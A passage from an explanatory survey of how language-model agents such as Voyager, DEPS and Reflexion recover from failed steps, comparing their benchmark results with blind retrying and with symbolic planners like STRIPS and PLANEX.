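|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Reflexion | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

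Voyager was clearly faster than AutoGPT, but the headline figure of 15.3 times faster for wooden tools comes from dividing AutoGPT's very uncertain 92 by Voyager's 6. Voyager made a diamond tool in only one run.

Reflexion's row is the most informative about repair, because Reflexion never made a wooden tool even though it had all of Voyager's feedback, including the progress messages, the execution errors and the critic. It was told only to explore and collect as many items as possible, with no curriculum to break this into manageable tasks. Voyager found 93% fewer items when its tasks came in random order, a larger drop than when the critic was removed. Program repair seems to work well when a person or another prompt has supplied a goal that the agent can already reach.

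Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when the older GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 was the critic in both versions, so good feedback was evidently not enough to make up for a weaker model. GPT-3.5 may have been worse at repair, or it may just have written worse first drafts.

### Where the loop breaks down

Wang and colleagues report that the agent sometimes gets stuck and never produces a working program. They also describe more specific failures:

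- The curriculum asked for a copper sword and a copper chestplate, which did not exist in the game.
- GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which does not burn in Minecraft.
- GPT-4 called functions that nobody had provided.
- The critic failed to recognize spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

The loop should handle calls to invented functions well, because the interpreter's error message includes the function's name. A task to craft a copper sword is harder to handle. The error would show that no such item exists, but the required answer format has only an explanation, a plan and a program, so the agent has no way to reject the task. It can substitute another item or use up its four rounds.

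The missed spider shows that the critic's judgment depends on indirect evidence. One worked example in its prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent has killed a zombie. Since the critic is given only the state after the run, flesh left over from an earlier fight could make it accept a failed attempt. The curriculum avoids some of these problems by not proposing tasks that can't be verified from text alone, such as building.

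### What later Minecraft agents found

Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, added screenshots to the same loop so that the agent could build things. They first replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o, changing the prompts as little as possible. The agent then needed 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe, 19 for a stone one and 25 for an iron one, compared with 6, 11 and 21 for the original. It made the iron pickaxe in only two of three runs. They suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 particularly well, though the comparison is rough with so few runs.

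The agent then attempted 50 building tests, from a simple pole to a portal. The critic marked 20 as successes, but a manual check confirmed only 18 because the critic had wrongly passed two pyramids. The agent succeeded in 12 of 25 tests on flat ground but only 6 of 25 on natural terrain, where it often failed to find a level place to build. Even after repeated failures, it did not make the necessary changes to its approach.

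This is what one would expect if Voyager's success at crafting owed much to its error messages. A crafting function can list missing planks, but no function told the builder that it was standing on a slope. Building is also a harder task for these models, so the messages may not explain the whole difference. Smyth and Suglia also point out that the agent gets feedback only after the whole program has run, so it can't correct a badly placed block halfway through.

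*Orak* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on many video games, gives them the same hand-written functions that Voyager used when they play Minecraft. A model's Minecraft score therefore partly reflects those functions, although every model gets the same help.

Agents with less help can do badly. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested a Minecraft agent with a different design, which navigated by vision. It completed every simple task but only 10% of difficult ones, and none that required a chain of steps, such as mining iron ore. Its plans included mining stone with bare hands and gathering wood in a desert, where it searched until time ran out.

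Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, studied what happens when the agent learns only whether a step succeeded. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, which other items each Minecraft item requires, and it made many mistakes. When they reported failures and asked it to correct its mistakes, it often repeated them.

Their agent, XENON, therefore leaves the diagnosis to an ordinary program. For each item, the program counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded and failed. It rules out an action that keeps failing, and the language model chooses among those that remain. If all three actions have failed repeatedly, the program treats the item's list of required items as wrong. It then uses the requirements of items with similar names that the agent has already obtained. For example, it might use the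 wooden pickaxe's list for a wooden axe.

Lee and colleagues report that XENON, running on the small model, outperformed earlier agents that used GPT-4 on a range of long tasks. It also handled changes to the game's rules, so it wasn't relying only on the model's prior knowledge of Minecraft. XENON has a reason for changing its means after a failure, but it doesn't need a language model to explain what went wrong. Its flexibility is narrow because its designers specified in advance that a failure must lie either in one of three actions or in the list of ingredients.

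## Explaining a failed plan and making a new one in DEPS

When a crafting step failed in Voyager, a hand-written function usually listed the missing ingredients. DEPS, another Minecraft agent from 2023, tells its language model only which step failed and what the agent is carrying, so the model has to supply the reason. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, argue that merely telling a model whether a step worked is often not enough for it to correct a faulty plan. (The Wang who led this work is not the Wang who led Voyager.)

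### From a failed step to a new plan

The model writes its plan as a list of subgoals in simple code. The step for making sticks looks like this:

craft({'stick':4}, {'planks':2}, null)

The first bracket holds the product, the second holds the materials, and the last entry is the tool, which this step doesn't need. Each step therefore includes its preconditions, though the model may get them wrong. A parser matches the step to one of 262 skills, and a controller trained to imitate recorded play carries it out. The step counts as done when the right item appears in the inventory.

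In a run that Wang and colleagues print in full, the agent is looking for a diamond. Its first plan mines two cobblestones and then makes a stone pickaxe from three. The loop deals with this as follows:

1. The controller cannot craft the pickaxe, so the step fails.
2. The descriptor, which is ordinary code, turns the game's data into text. It lists the steps that worked, the step that failed and the inventory, which contains two cobblestones.
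3. The explainer, a language model, writes that the pickaxe needs three cobblestones and the agent has only two.
4. The planner, also a language model, writes a new plan that starts from the current inventory and first mines one more cobblestone.

Wang and colleagues summarize the whole system in five equations:

d_t = f_DESC(s_{t−1})

p_t = CONCAT(p_{t−1}, d_t)

P_t = f_LM(p_t)

g_t ~ f_S(P_t, s_{t−1})

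a_t ~ π(a_t | s_{t−1}, g_t)

The descriptor, f_DESC, turns the latest state of the game, s, into a description, d. The scaffold appends d to the prompt, p, and the language model, f_LM, writes a plan, P, from it. A selector, f_S, picks the next subgoal, g, from the plan. The controller's policy, π, then picks an action, a, such as a movement or a mouse click. The sign ~ means that the system samples the choice from a probability distribution.

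The explanation has no symbol of its own because it is part of what f_LM does. But according to the paper's appendix, the Minecraft planner was OpenAI's Codex and the explainer was another OpenAI model, text-davinci-03. So the "self-explanation" Wang and colleagues describe was one model explaining why another model's plan had failed.

### Seven failures on the way to a diamond

In the printed run, the agent failed seven times before it got a diamond. The table shows what the explainer wrote after each failure, and whether one could find the same fault by comparing the failed step with the inventory.

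| Failed step | Explanation | Visible from the step and the inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Craft a stone pickaxe from 3 cobblestones and 2 sticks | Only 2 cobblestones | Yes |
| Mine a diamond with a stone pickaxe | Needs an iron pickaxe | No |
| Smelt an iron ingot in a furnace | No furnace | Yes |
| Craft a furnace from 8 cobblestones | Only 6 cobblestones | Yes |
| Craft a furnace from 8 cobblestones, with no tool | Needs a crafting table, which the agent does not have | No |
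| Craft an iron pickaxe from 3 ingots and 2 sticks | Only 1 ingot | Yes |
| Craft an iron pickaxe from 3 ingots and 2 sticks | No sticks | Yes |

A few lines of code could have made five of these seven diagnoses, most of them before the agent did anything, because the failed step already listed what it needed. After the second failure, the planner wrote a plan to make an iron pickaxe from three ingots, but the plan smelted only one ingot, used a furnace the agent didn't have, and provided no sticks. Gaps in that plan caused all five later failures, and each new plan fixed only the fault that had just come up.

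The second diagnosis is more impressive because an iron pickaxe appears in neither the failed step nor the inventory, so the explainer had to supply the fact that mining diamonds requires one. The planner then made the pickaxe a subgoal, along with mining and smelting iron.

The fifth explanation is partly false, because the inventory did list a crafting table. The step actually failed because it named no tool. A planner that took the explanation literally would have crafted a second table. The new plan instead named the existing table and worked, so a correct repair can follow an incorrect diagnosis.

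The prompts also contain worked diagnoses. In one of the explainer's three examples, the agent tries to craft sticks, and the explanation is that it has no planks and must make some first. The planner's prompt shows two failures and their repairs in the course of making a stone sword, which was also one of the test tasks.

Every worked explanation for Minecraft is that an item or tool was missing. None is that the plan was fine and the step should be tried again, although this must often have been true. The controller obtained an oak log in only 39% of tests lasting 600 game steps, and when it fails to find a tree in time, the plan may not be at fault.

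### Choosing the nearest subgoal

The "select" in DEPS is a separate mechanism. Many plans contain subgoals that the agent can complete in any order. To make a bed, for example, it needs wood and wool. If sheep are nearby and the agent goes for the wood first, the sheep may wander off before it returns.

The selector is a neural network that looks at the current state and predicts how many game steps each available subgoal would take. It learned this from recordings of agents completing such subgoals. If μ(g, s) is its prediction for subgoal g in state s, it chooses g with probability

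f(g | s, P) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))

where the sum runs over all the subgoals g′ that the agent could start now. If the predictions for two subgoals were 2 and 3, for instance, it would choose the quicker one 73% of the time.

Choosing the quicker of two means is part of means-end reasoning, but the selector makes this choice without the language model. It also does so before anything has failed, so its benefits, though sometimes large, should not count as recovery. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent two, three or four interchangeable subgoals, the selector raised the success rate by 22.3, 29.2 and 32.6 points, respectively, compared with attempting them in a fixed order.

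### The main results

The main experiment compared DEPS with five earlier methods of planning with a language model, all using the same controller. The agent attempted each task 30 times, always starting with an empty inventory. Wang and colleagues count 71 tasks, but the groups they list contain 69, and the averages match 69.

| Method | How it plans | Model | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
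| Zero-shot planner | One list of steps, no feedback | text-davinci-03 | 15.4% |
| ProgPrompt | One program, no feedback | Codex | 16.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | One list, tracking the inventory in writing | text-davinci-03 | 18.9% |
| Inner Monologue | One step at a time, with feedback | text-davinci-03 | 21.6% |
| Code as Policies | One program that repeats steps until they work | Codex | 25.8% |
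| DEPS without selector | Whole plan, explanation and new plan after a failure | Codex | 39.4% |
| DEPS | The same, with the selector | Codex | 48.6% |

Replanning with explanations put DEPS almost 18 points ahead of Inner Monologue, and the selector added another 9. Code as Policies was the strongest earlier method. The example in its prompt puts each step in a loop that runs until the item is in the inventory, which is close to pure retrying.

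DEPS succeeded on the diamond task in 0.59% of runs. A nonzero rate that low isn't possible with only 30 runs, so there must have been many more, with perhaps one success in 170. Wang and colleagues call this result on par with earlier work, but VPT, which was trained on human play and then by reinforcement learning, had reached 20% in games twice as long.

The controller caused much of the failure. With a perfect controller, DEPS got the diamond in 60% of runs. In a text-only version of Minecraft, which keeps the crafting and mining rules but needs no controller, it succeeded on 57% of the complex tool tasks, compared with 13.8% in the real game. Even a correct plan often failed in the real game. The zero-shot planner had a complete recipe for a stone sword in its prompt but made the sword in only 16.7% of runs. It may have copied the recipe badly, but more likely the controller was unreliable,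 in which case the remedy is to try again.

### More rounds of replanning

Wang and colleagues also limited how many times the agent could replan. With zero rounds, it had to stick with its first plan. In the last column, the only limits were the length of the game and the amount of text Codex could read, which allowed seven or eight rounds.

| Task group | 0 rounds | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | No set limit |
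|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items | 28.6% | 50.6% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Simple tools | 37.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Hunting and food | 15.1% | 20.1% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 62.4% |
| Digging down | 15.9% | 17.4% | 48.3% | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| Equipment | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 15.2% | 29.2% |
| Complex tools | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 13.8% |
| Iron items | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
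| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

On the hardest tasks, most of the gain came after the fifth round. This fits the published diamond run, in which the agent had to fix seven faults in sequence and would have failed with a limit of five rounds. But each round also gave the controller another try at whatever had gone wrong, which alone would raise these figures somewhat. The agent kept its inventory between rounds, as Voyager did, so later attempts started closer to the goal.

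The gains in the table also include the effect of the selector, because the last column is the score of full DEPS, while the agent with zero rounds apparently had no selector. On complex tools, DEPS without the selector reached 5.7%, so the selector accounts for about 8 of the 13 points gained. Its share is similar for iron items but small for basic items, where DEPS reached 75.7% without it.

### Replanning with and without an explanation

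The main comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. Wang and colleagues write that all methods used the same language model, but they list Codex for DEPS and text-davinci-03 for Inner Monologue. The appendix also reports DEPS running on "GPT-3", which seems to be text-davinci-03. With task groups weighted by size and the diamond task counted as zero, this version averages about 43% success, still twice Inner Monologue's average. The choice of model therefore explains little of the gap.

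The prompt formats are a bigger problem, because Inner Monologue chose one step at a time while DEPS wrote whole plans with quantities, materials and tools. The Inner Monologue prompt also included some reasoning about preconditions. In one of its examples, the agent notes that a wooden pickaxe needs planks and sticks on a crafting table, fails to craft the pickaxe, and then makes the table. The two methods therefore differed in several ways at once, and both used verbal reasoning.

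Only one test removed the explanation but kept the replanning. It is in the appendix and used ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, instead of Minecraft. Wang and colleagues ran ten tasks five times each. They compared a planner that wrote a single plan, the same planner with replanning and some text feedback, and DEPS without its selector.

| Task type (number of runs) | Single plan | Replanning | Replanning with description and explanation |
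|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere (15) | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Clean it first (10) | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Cool it first (10) | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Heat it first (5) | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Put two objects somewhere (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Look at it under a lamp (5) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All tasks (50) | 10% | 52% | 76% |

Replanning alone added 42 points, and the description and explanation together added another 24. This is the best evidence in the paper that the explanation helps, since chance would not often produce a gap of 12 successes in 50 runs. But seven of the 12 came from the two cooling tasks, one of which was to put a cool tomato on a countertop. The DEPS prompt has a worked example in which the agent puts a tomato in a cabinet, explains that it isn't cool enough, and takes it to the fridge. The appendix does not print the prompt for the planner that replanned without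 explaining, so the example, rather than the explanation, may have made the difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried DEPS on a simulated table with a robot arm. It succeeded in 80% of runs, but a planner that never replanned had the same score on each of the five tasks. Explaining a failure doesn't help when later plans are usually no better than the first.

### Unmet preconditions in symbolic AI

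Programs could turn an unmet precondition into a subgoal long before language models existed. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. Its method, means-ends analysis, compares the current state with the goal, picks an action that would reduce the difference, and checks whether the action's conditions hold. If they don't, meeting them becomes the next subgoal. Given Minecraft's recipes, such a program would respond to a lack of sticks by selecting the action that crafts them, and if it had no planks, getting planks would become the next subgoal. But a person has to write down the actions and their conditions first.

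STRIPS, a planner for the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, used the same idea. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes each action by what must be true beforehand, what it makes true and what it makes false. To fetch a box from the next room, STRIPS first selects the action of pushing the box through the door. This requires the robot to be in the room with the box, so going there becomes a subgoal.

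A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out the plan. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (1971), Fikes explains how it worked out, for each point in a plan of n actions, the facts that the rest of the plan depends on. He calls this set of facts a kernel. The last kernel, K_{n+1}, contains the facts that prove the goal. The others follow by working backwards:

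K_i = C_i ∪ (K_{i+1} − A_i)

C_i is the set of facts that action i requires, and A_i is the set of facts that it makes true. Just before the robot takes action i, every fact in C_i must be true, along with any fact that the later steps require and action i will not make true.

Suppose the plan is to chop a tree, turn the log into planks and turn the planks into sticks. The kernels, from last to first, are having sticks, having planks, having a log, and having a tree within reach. Before every action, PLANEX looks for the latest kernel that is true and carries out the action that follows it. If someone hands the agent planks, it goes straight to crafting sticks. If chopping produces no log but the tree is still there, it chops again. If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS to find a way to make any one of them true. STRIPS could then plan to take planks from an abandoned house, but only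 if someone had already described that action.

Fikes gives the example of a robot that must push three boxes together using a partly wrong map. It bumps into a box it did not know about, adds the box to its map and tries the same action again by another path. It then finds that two of the boxes are already touching, so it skips a push. When a door turns out to be closed, no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a route through two other doors, and the robot then returns to the last step of its original plan. Fikes was describing a run he anticipated, but he and his colleagues report a year later that PLANEX was controlling the real robot.

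Retrying, skipping steps and finding a new route are thus all possible without a language model, and PLANEX writes no explanation because the fact it cannot prove serves as the diagnosis. PLANEX also guarantees that the rest of the plan will complete the task if a kernel is true in the world and every action has its described effects. DEPS has no such guarantee. For example, it planned to make a pickaxe from three cobblestones after mining only two. Even in the text-only Minecraft, where no controller could fail, it missed the diamond in half of its runs. A symbolic planner with the correct recipes and enough time to search would not make such errors.

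The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the action descriptions. If a box is too heavy and no one listed weight as a condition, the kernel stays true and PLANEX will presumably keep pushing. It can't discover a precondition that nobody wrote down, whereas the DEPS explainer named the iron pickaxe after being told only that the attempt had failed. DEPS didn't need to be given the recipes for its test tasks, apart from the few in its prompts.

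That knowledge came from text about Minecraft. When Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on such text, it reached success rates of 70% to 90% on four simple crafting tasks, compared with 40% to 60% for an untuned 70-billion-parameter version. The explainer would have much less knowledge to draw on in a domain that people have written little about.

DEPS also depends on people for its skills and its descriptor, and it gets its inventory directly from the game. The symbolic planner SIPE made a similar simplification. Wilkins (1984) explains in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* that SIPE's execution monitor assumes new information arrives already expressed as logical statements.

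## Carrying lessons from one attempt to the next in Reflexion

Voyager and DEPS repair a plan partway through, and the agent keeps whatever it has already collected. Reflexion resets the environment after an attempt ends and starts again. The model carries over only a short text it has written about what went wrong and what to do differently. Any improvement on the second attempt therefore can't come from leftover progress, though it can still come from luck.

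Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divide the agent into an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The loop runs as follows:

1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task. In the household tasks it uses ReAct, a style of prompting in which the model writes down a thought before it acts.
2. The evaluator scores the record of the attempt, usually as a plain success or failure.
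3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the record, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson.
4. The scaffold stores the lesson, resets the environment and adds the stored lessons to the actor's next prompt.
5. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

The memory holds the last three lessons in household tasks and question answering, and only one in programming, because the models of the time could not read long prompts. *CoMem* (2026), a later paper on agent memory, writes the loop as

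y_k ~ p_θ(· | x, r_1, …, r_{k−1})

Here y_k is the k-th attempt, p_θ is the language model with weights θ, x is the task, and each r is a lesson from an earlier failure. Without the lessons, the formula describes resampling.

### What "verbal reinforcement learning" means

Shinn and colleagues call their method verbal reinforcement learning. Like a reinforcement-learning system, the agent acts, receives a reward and changes its behaviour. Shinn and colleagues define the policy as the memory and the model's weights together, so adding a lesson to the memory changes the policy even though the weights stay the same.

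Both kinds of system also have to work out which of many actions caused a failure, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A reinforcement-learning system typically needs many trials to do this, while Reflexion prompts a language model to identify the mistake after a single trial.

Shinn and colleagues compare the lesson to a gradient, which gives the direction to shift each weight in a learning system to increase the reward. But Reflexion doesn't calculate whether a lesson will increase the reward, and the agent keeps a new lesson even if the next attempt goes no better. The agent uses each lesson only for the task that produced it and starts the next task with an empty memory. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

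### Three ways of detecting failure

ALFWorld, the text game of household chores that also appeared in the DEPS tests, reports only when a task is complete, so Reflexion needs another way to detect that an unfinished attempt has failed. One version uses a fixed rule that counts an attempt as failed if the agent repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. Another version asks a language model to judge. With the fixed rule, the agent doesn't have to notice that it is stuck, but it still has to work out why.

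HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scaffold checks whether the agent's answer exactly matches the correct one and reports only right or wrong. The agent would not have this help with a question nobody had answered.

On programming tasks, the model writes its own tests, and the scaffold runs up to six of them on each draft. The benchmark's hidden tests grade only the agent's final program. This is the most independent of the three arrangements, but it fails when the model writes bad tests.

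### Results in household tasks and question answering

With the fixed rule and GPT-3 as the actor, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts. The baseline had the same resets but no lessons. In the code that Shinn and colleagues published, it is the same program with the memory switched off. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and completed roughly 100 tasks, about 22 percentage points fewer than Reflexion, so extra attempts alone did not produce Reflexion's result.

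However, a lesson could be useful without diagnosing the failure. Baseline agents often believed they were holding an object they had never picked up. The lessons removed almost all of these errors, which does look like diagnosis. Their other main benefit was helping agents search rooms with too many drawers and shelves to check in one attempt. A note about which places the agent has already searched, or which desk it saw the lamp on, helps even if the agent has misunderstood why it failed.

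The question-answering experiment has a stricter control. Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the relevant passages, so that it only had to reason about them, and compared showing it its last attempt with also showing it a written reflection. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the reflection, or eight questions out of 100. The agent could see its mistake in both conditions, so the difference is evidence that explaining the mistake helps.

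### Results in programming

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one draft | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, hard problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval was a record at the time, and the LeetCode score rose from three problems to six. But the agent could test and revise its programs, while the baseline in the table was a single untested draft, so the gains could come from the tests, the extra drafts or the reflections.

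Shinn and colleagues separated these causes on the 50 Rust problems:

| Version | Writes tests | Writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | No | No | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | No | Yes | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | Yes | No | 60% |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and sometimes made a correct program worse. With tests but no reflections, it received error reports and could revise, but it solved no more problems than GPT-4 did with one draft. According to Shinn and colleagues, the tests and the compiler caught errors, but the agent's changes did not address them.

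This is the paper's best evidence for diagnosis, because full Reflexion and the version without reflections had the same kind of feedback and the same opportunity to revise. If an agent only needed more drafts and a signal to stop, running tests without reflecting should have helped. Voyager's ablations did not isolate the effect of explanation in this way.

The evidence is still thin. The four scores correspond to 30, 26, 30 and 34 solved problems, so the case for reflection rests on a difference of four problems. Even if the reflections never made the agent fail a problem it would otherwise have solved, all four problems would favor the same version by chance one time in eight. Shinn and colleagues report one figure for each version, with no repeated runs. Their appendix's outlines of the prompts for both reduced versions also still list the part the experiment was supposed to remove. This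 is probably a copying mistake, but it leaves some doubt about which prompts the model received.

### Where Reflexion did not help

WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion there on 100 requests and stopped after four attempts because the agent was not improving. Its reflections were also unhelpful. The researchers conclude that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require "a significant amount of diversity and exploration". In ALFWorld, the agent can see which actions are available, and a vague query can work in a Wikipedia search, but a shop's search engine may need one particular wording. An agent can know that it bought the wrong product without knowing which query would find the right one.

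The loss on MBPP Python came from faulty tests, probably because correct programs often failed them. Of the programs that failed the model's tests, 59% were in fact correct, the highest rate of the four benchmarks Shinn and colleagues analysed. The agent then had to explain an error that did not exist, and could break a working program while trying to fix it. Shinn and colleagues emphasize the opposite error: 16% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval Python. But accepting a wrong first draft cannot push the score below GPT-4's, because GPT-4 alone would have submitted that draft too. MBPP Rust had the same 16% rate and still improved.

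A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval Python with or without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues infer that the ability to self-correct emerges in stronger, larger models. Their question-answering results fit this less well, because the older text-davinci-003 improved more than GPT-4 when the agent had to look up the facts itself. It rose from 30% to 55%, while GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51%.

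### Tests against blind retries in 2026

Researchers still use Reflexion as a baseline. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model using Reflexion solved 66.1% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt, 76.0% within two attempts and 80.7% within three. These scores are not compared with scores for retrying without the lessons, so they don't show how much the lessons contributed.

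Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *VRL-Bench*. They gave each agent up to six attempts and used the same first attempt for every method, so the methods differed only in what the agent carried forward after a failure. The tasks came from WebShop and from MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks such as logging in. The table shows the share of tasks solved within six attempts.

| Model | MiniWoB, blind retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, blind retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
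|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Only GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain on WebShop is clearly more than chance. It shows that Reflexion can help on this benchmark, where it failed in 2023. To achieve this gain, Reflexion used 3.6 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task as blind retrying did. All three models are light, and Bai and colleagues switched off or minimized their step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may make better use of their lessons.

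Bai and colleagues also reran Reflexion's ALFWorld and HotPotQA tests with GPT-4o mini. On ALFWorld, the agent with lessons had solved 76.1% of the tasks after three attempts, compared with 67.2% for the agent without them. The agent with lessons then solved no more, while the agent without them kept improving and reached 74.6% after six attempts. In the 2023 tests, the baseline without lessons had stalled instead. On HotPotQA, the agent with lessons finished at 49% and the agent without them at 50%. The agent without lessons recovered 14 of the 64 questions it had first failed, whereas none of the baselines recovered any in 2023.

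The lessons did change the agent's behavior. When Bai and colleagues showed the lessons only some of the time on ALFWorld, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed attempt in 10.9% of attempts with lessons in view and 37.6% of those without. None of the 304 exact repeats across the ALFWorld runs succeeded, but the agent also failed about four-fifths of the time when it tried something new. The final scores with and without lessons were close, but the agent solved 15 tasks only with lessons and 13 only without them.

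A lesson can also keep an agent using the wrong approach. *CoMem* suggests this happens because the model that failed also writes the lessons, so they tend to repeat one explanation. In one WebShop case, an agent using Reflexion bought the wrong packet of kosher salt and then bought the same packet five more times.

Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², asks the model to list several strategies and divide the remaining attempts among them. On the salt task, the agent tried other products and succeeded on the fourth attempt. VEX² did better than blind retrying for all three models on both benchmarks, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. This is closer to means-end reasoning than relying on a single lesson, because the agent keeps other means available in case its explanation is wrong.

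*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the weight updates that Reflexion left out. During training, the model attempts a task, reflects and tries again. On FrozenLake, a small grid-crossing game, replacing the reflection with the record of the first attempt and a general instruction to retry slowed learning and substantially lowered the final reward.

### Lessons for other tasks

Many newer agents keep their lessons for later tasks. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges each finished task without seeing the correct answer, writes lessons from both successes and failures, and retrieves the most relevant ones for the next task. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent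 had one attempt at each task, so extra attempts can't explain the gains. But lessons from successes may account for part of them, so these results don't isolate the effect of learning from failure.

A wrong lesson does more damage when an agent applies it to other tasks. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a user's code repositories with more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity). The correct answer was that there were none, and the model that wrote a lesson from this task could see that answer. The model's lesson was to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks where such repositories existed, the agent retrieved this lesson, answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each.

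Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, tested how often such collections of lessons help. They used two existing memory systems with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated phone apps. Average success was 55.5% with all the lessons and 54.1% with none, but the effects of individual collections varied widely. One collection raised a model's success on ALFWorld from 74.9% to 97.5%, while another lowered the same model's success on AppWorld by 69.6 points. In some cases, the same procedure produced a helpful or a harmful collection depending on the order of the training tasks and on chance.

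The agent could not identify which lessons were harmful. One lesson was to always give a non-empty answer when finishing a task, although many AppWorld tasks call for no answer. The model that reviewed the lessons marked this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It reviewed only attempts made with the lesson in the prompt, so it could not compare them with attempts made without it.

Pham and colleagues therefore include groups of lessons at random in practice tasks and compare average success with and without each group. This difference is of the same kind as ΔP in the experiments on rats. Keeping the groups that helped, and choosing among several collections by their practice scores, raised average success to 66.9%. Most of the gain came from choosing the best collection, which reached 66.4% on its own. When the agent used its own judgment to decide which lessons to keep, success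 was 53.8%, slightly lower than with no lessons.

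## Whether diagnosis does better than extra attempts

When an agent explains a failure and then tries again, a success may be due to the explanation or just to the extra attempt. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, blind retrying succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. To show that diagnosis helps, the agent has to exceed this baseline with the same number of attempts.

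### The DEPS rounds against independent plans

DEPS succeeded more often when Wang and colleagues let it replan more often, and the formula estimates how much of that rise repetition could explain. When the agent had to keep its first plan, it made basic items in 28.6% of runs. With five rounds of replanning, it had six plans and succeeded in 79.8% of runs, below the roughly 87% expected from six independent plans. For complex tools, the agent succeeded in 0.5% of runs with only its first plan. With no set limit on replanning, it had up to nine plans and succeeded in 13.8% of runs, above the formula's estimate of about 4%. The table makes the same comparison for every group except the diamond task, which no first plan completed.

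| Task group | Formula, six plans | DEPS, five rounds | Formula, nine plans | DEPS, no set limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items | 87% | 79.8% | 95% | 79.8% |
| Simple tools | 94% | 79.2% | 98% | 79.5% |
| Hunting and food | 63% | 40.8% | 77% | 62.4% |
| Digging down | 65% | 50.7% | 79% | 53.3% |
| Equipment | 18% | 15.2% | 25% | 29.2% |
| Complex tools | 3% | 1.9% | 4% | 13.8% |
| Iron items | 4% | 2.9% | 5% | 12.6% |

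With five rounds, DEPS fell short of the formula in every group. This counts less against diagnosis than it seems to, because the formula overstates what independent retries would achieve when p is an average over different tasks. Suppose a group has two tasks, one that the agent never completes and one that it completes 57.2% of the time, for an average of 28.6%. Within six attempts, the agent never completes the first task and almost always completes the second, so the group average is about 50%, not the 87% the formula gives. The formula is too high because 1 − (1 − p)^n is concave in p (its curve flattens as p grows), and the average of a concave function is never higher than its value at the average.

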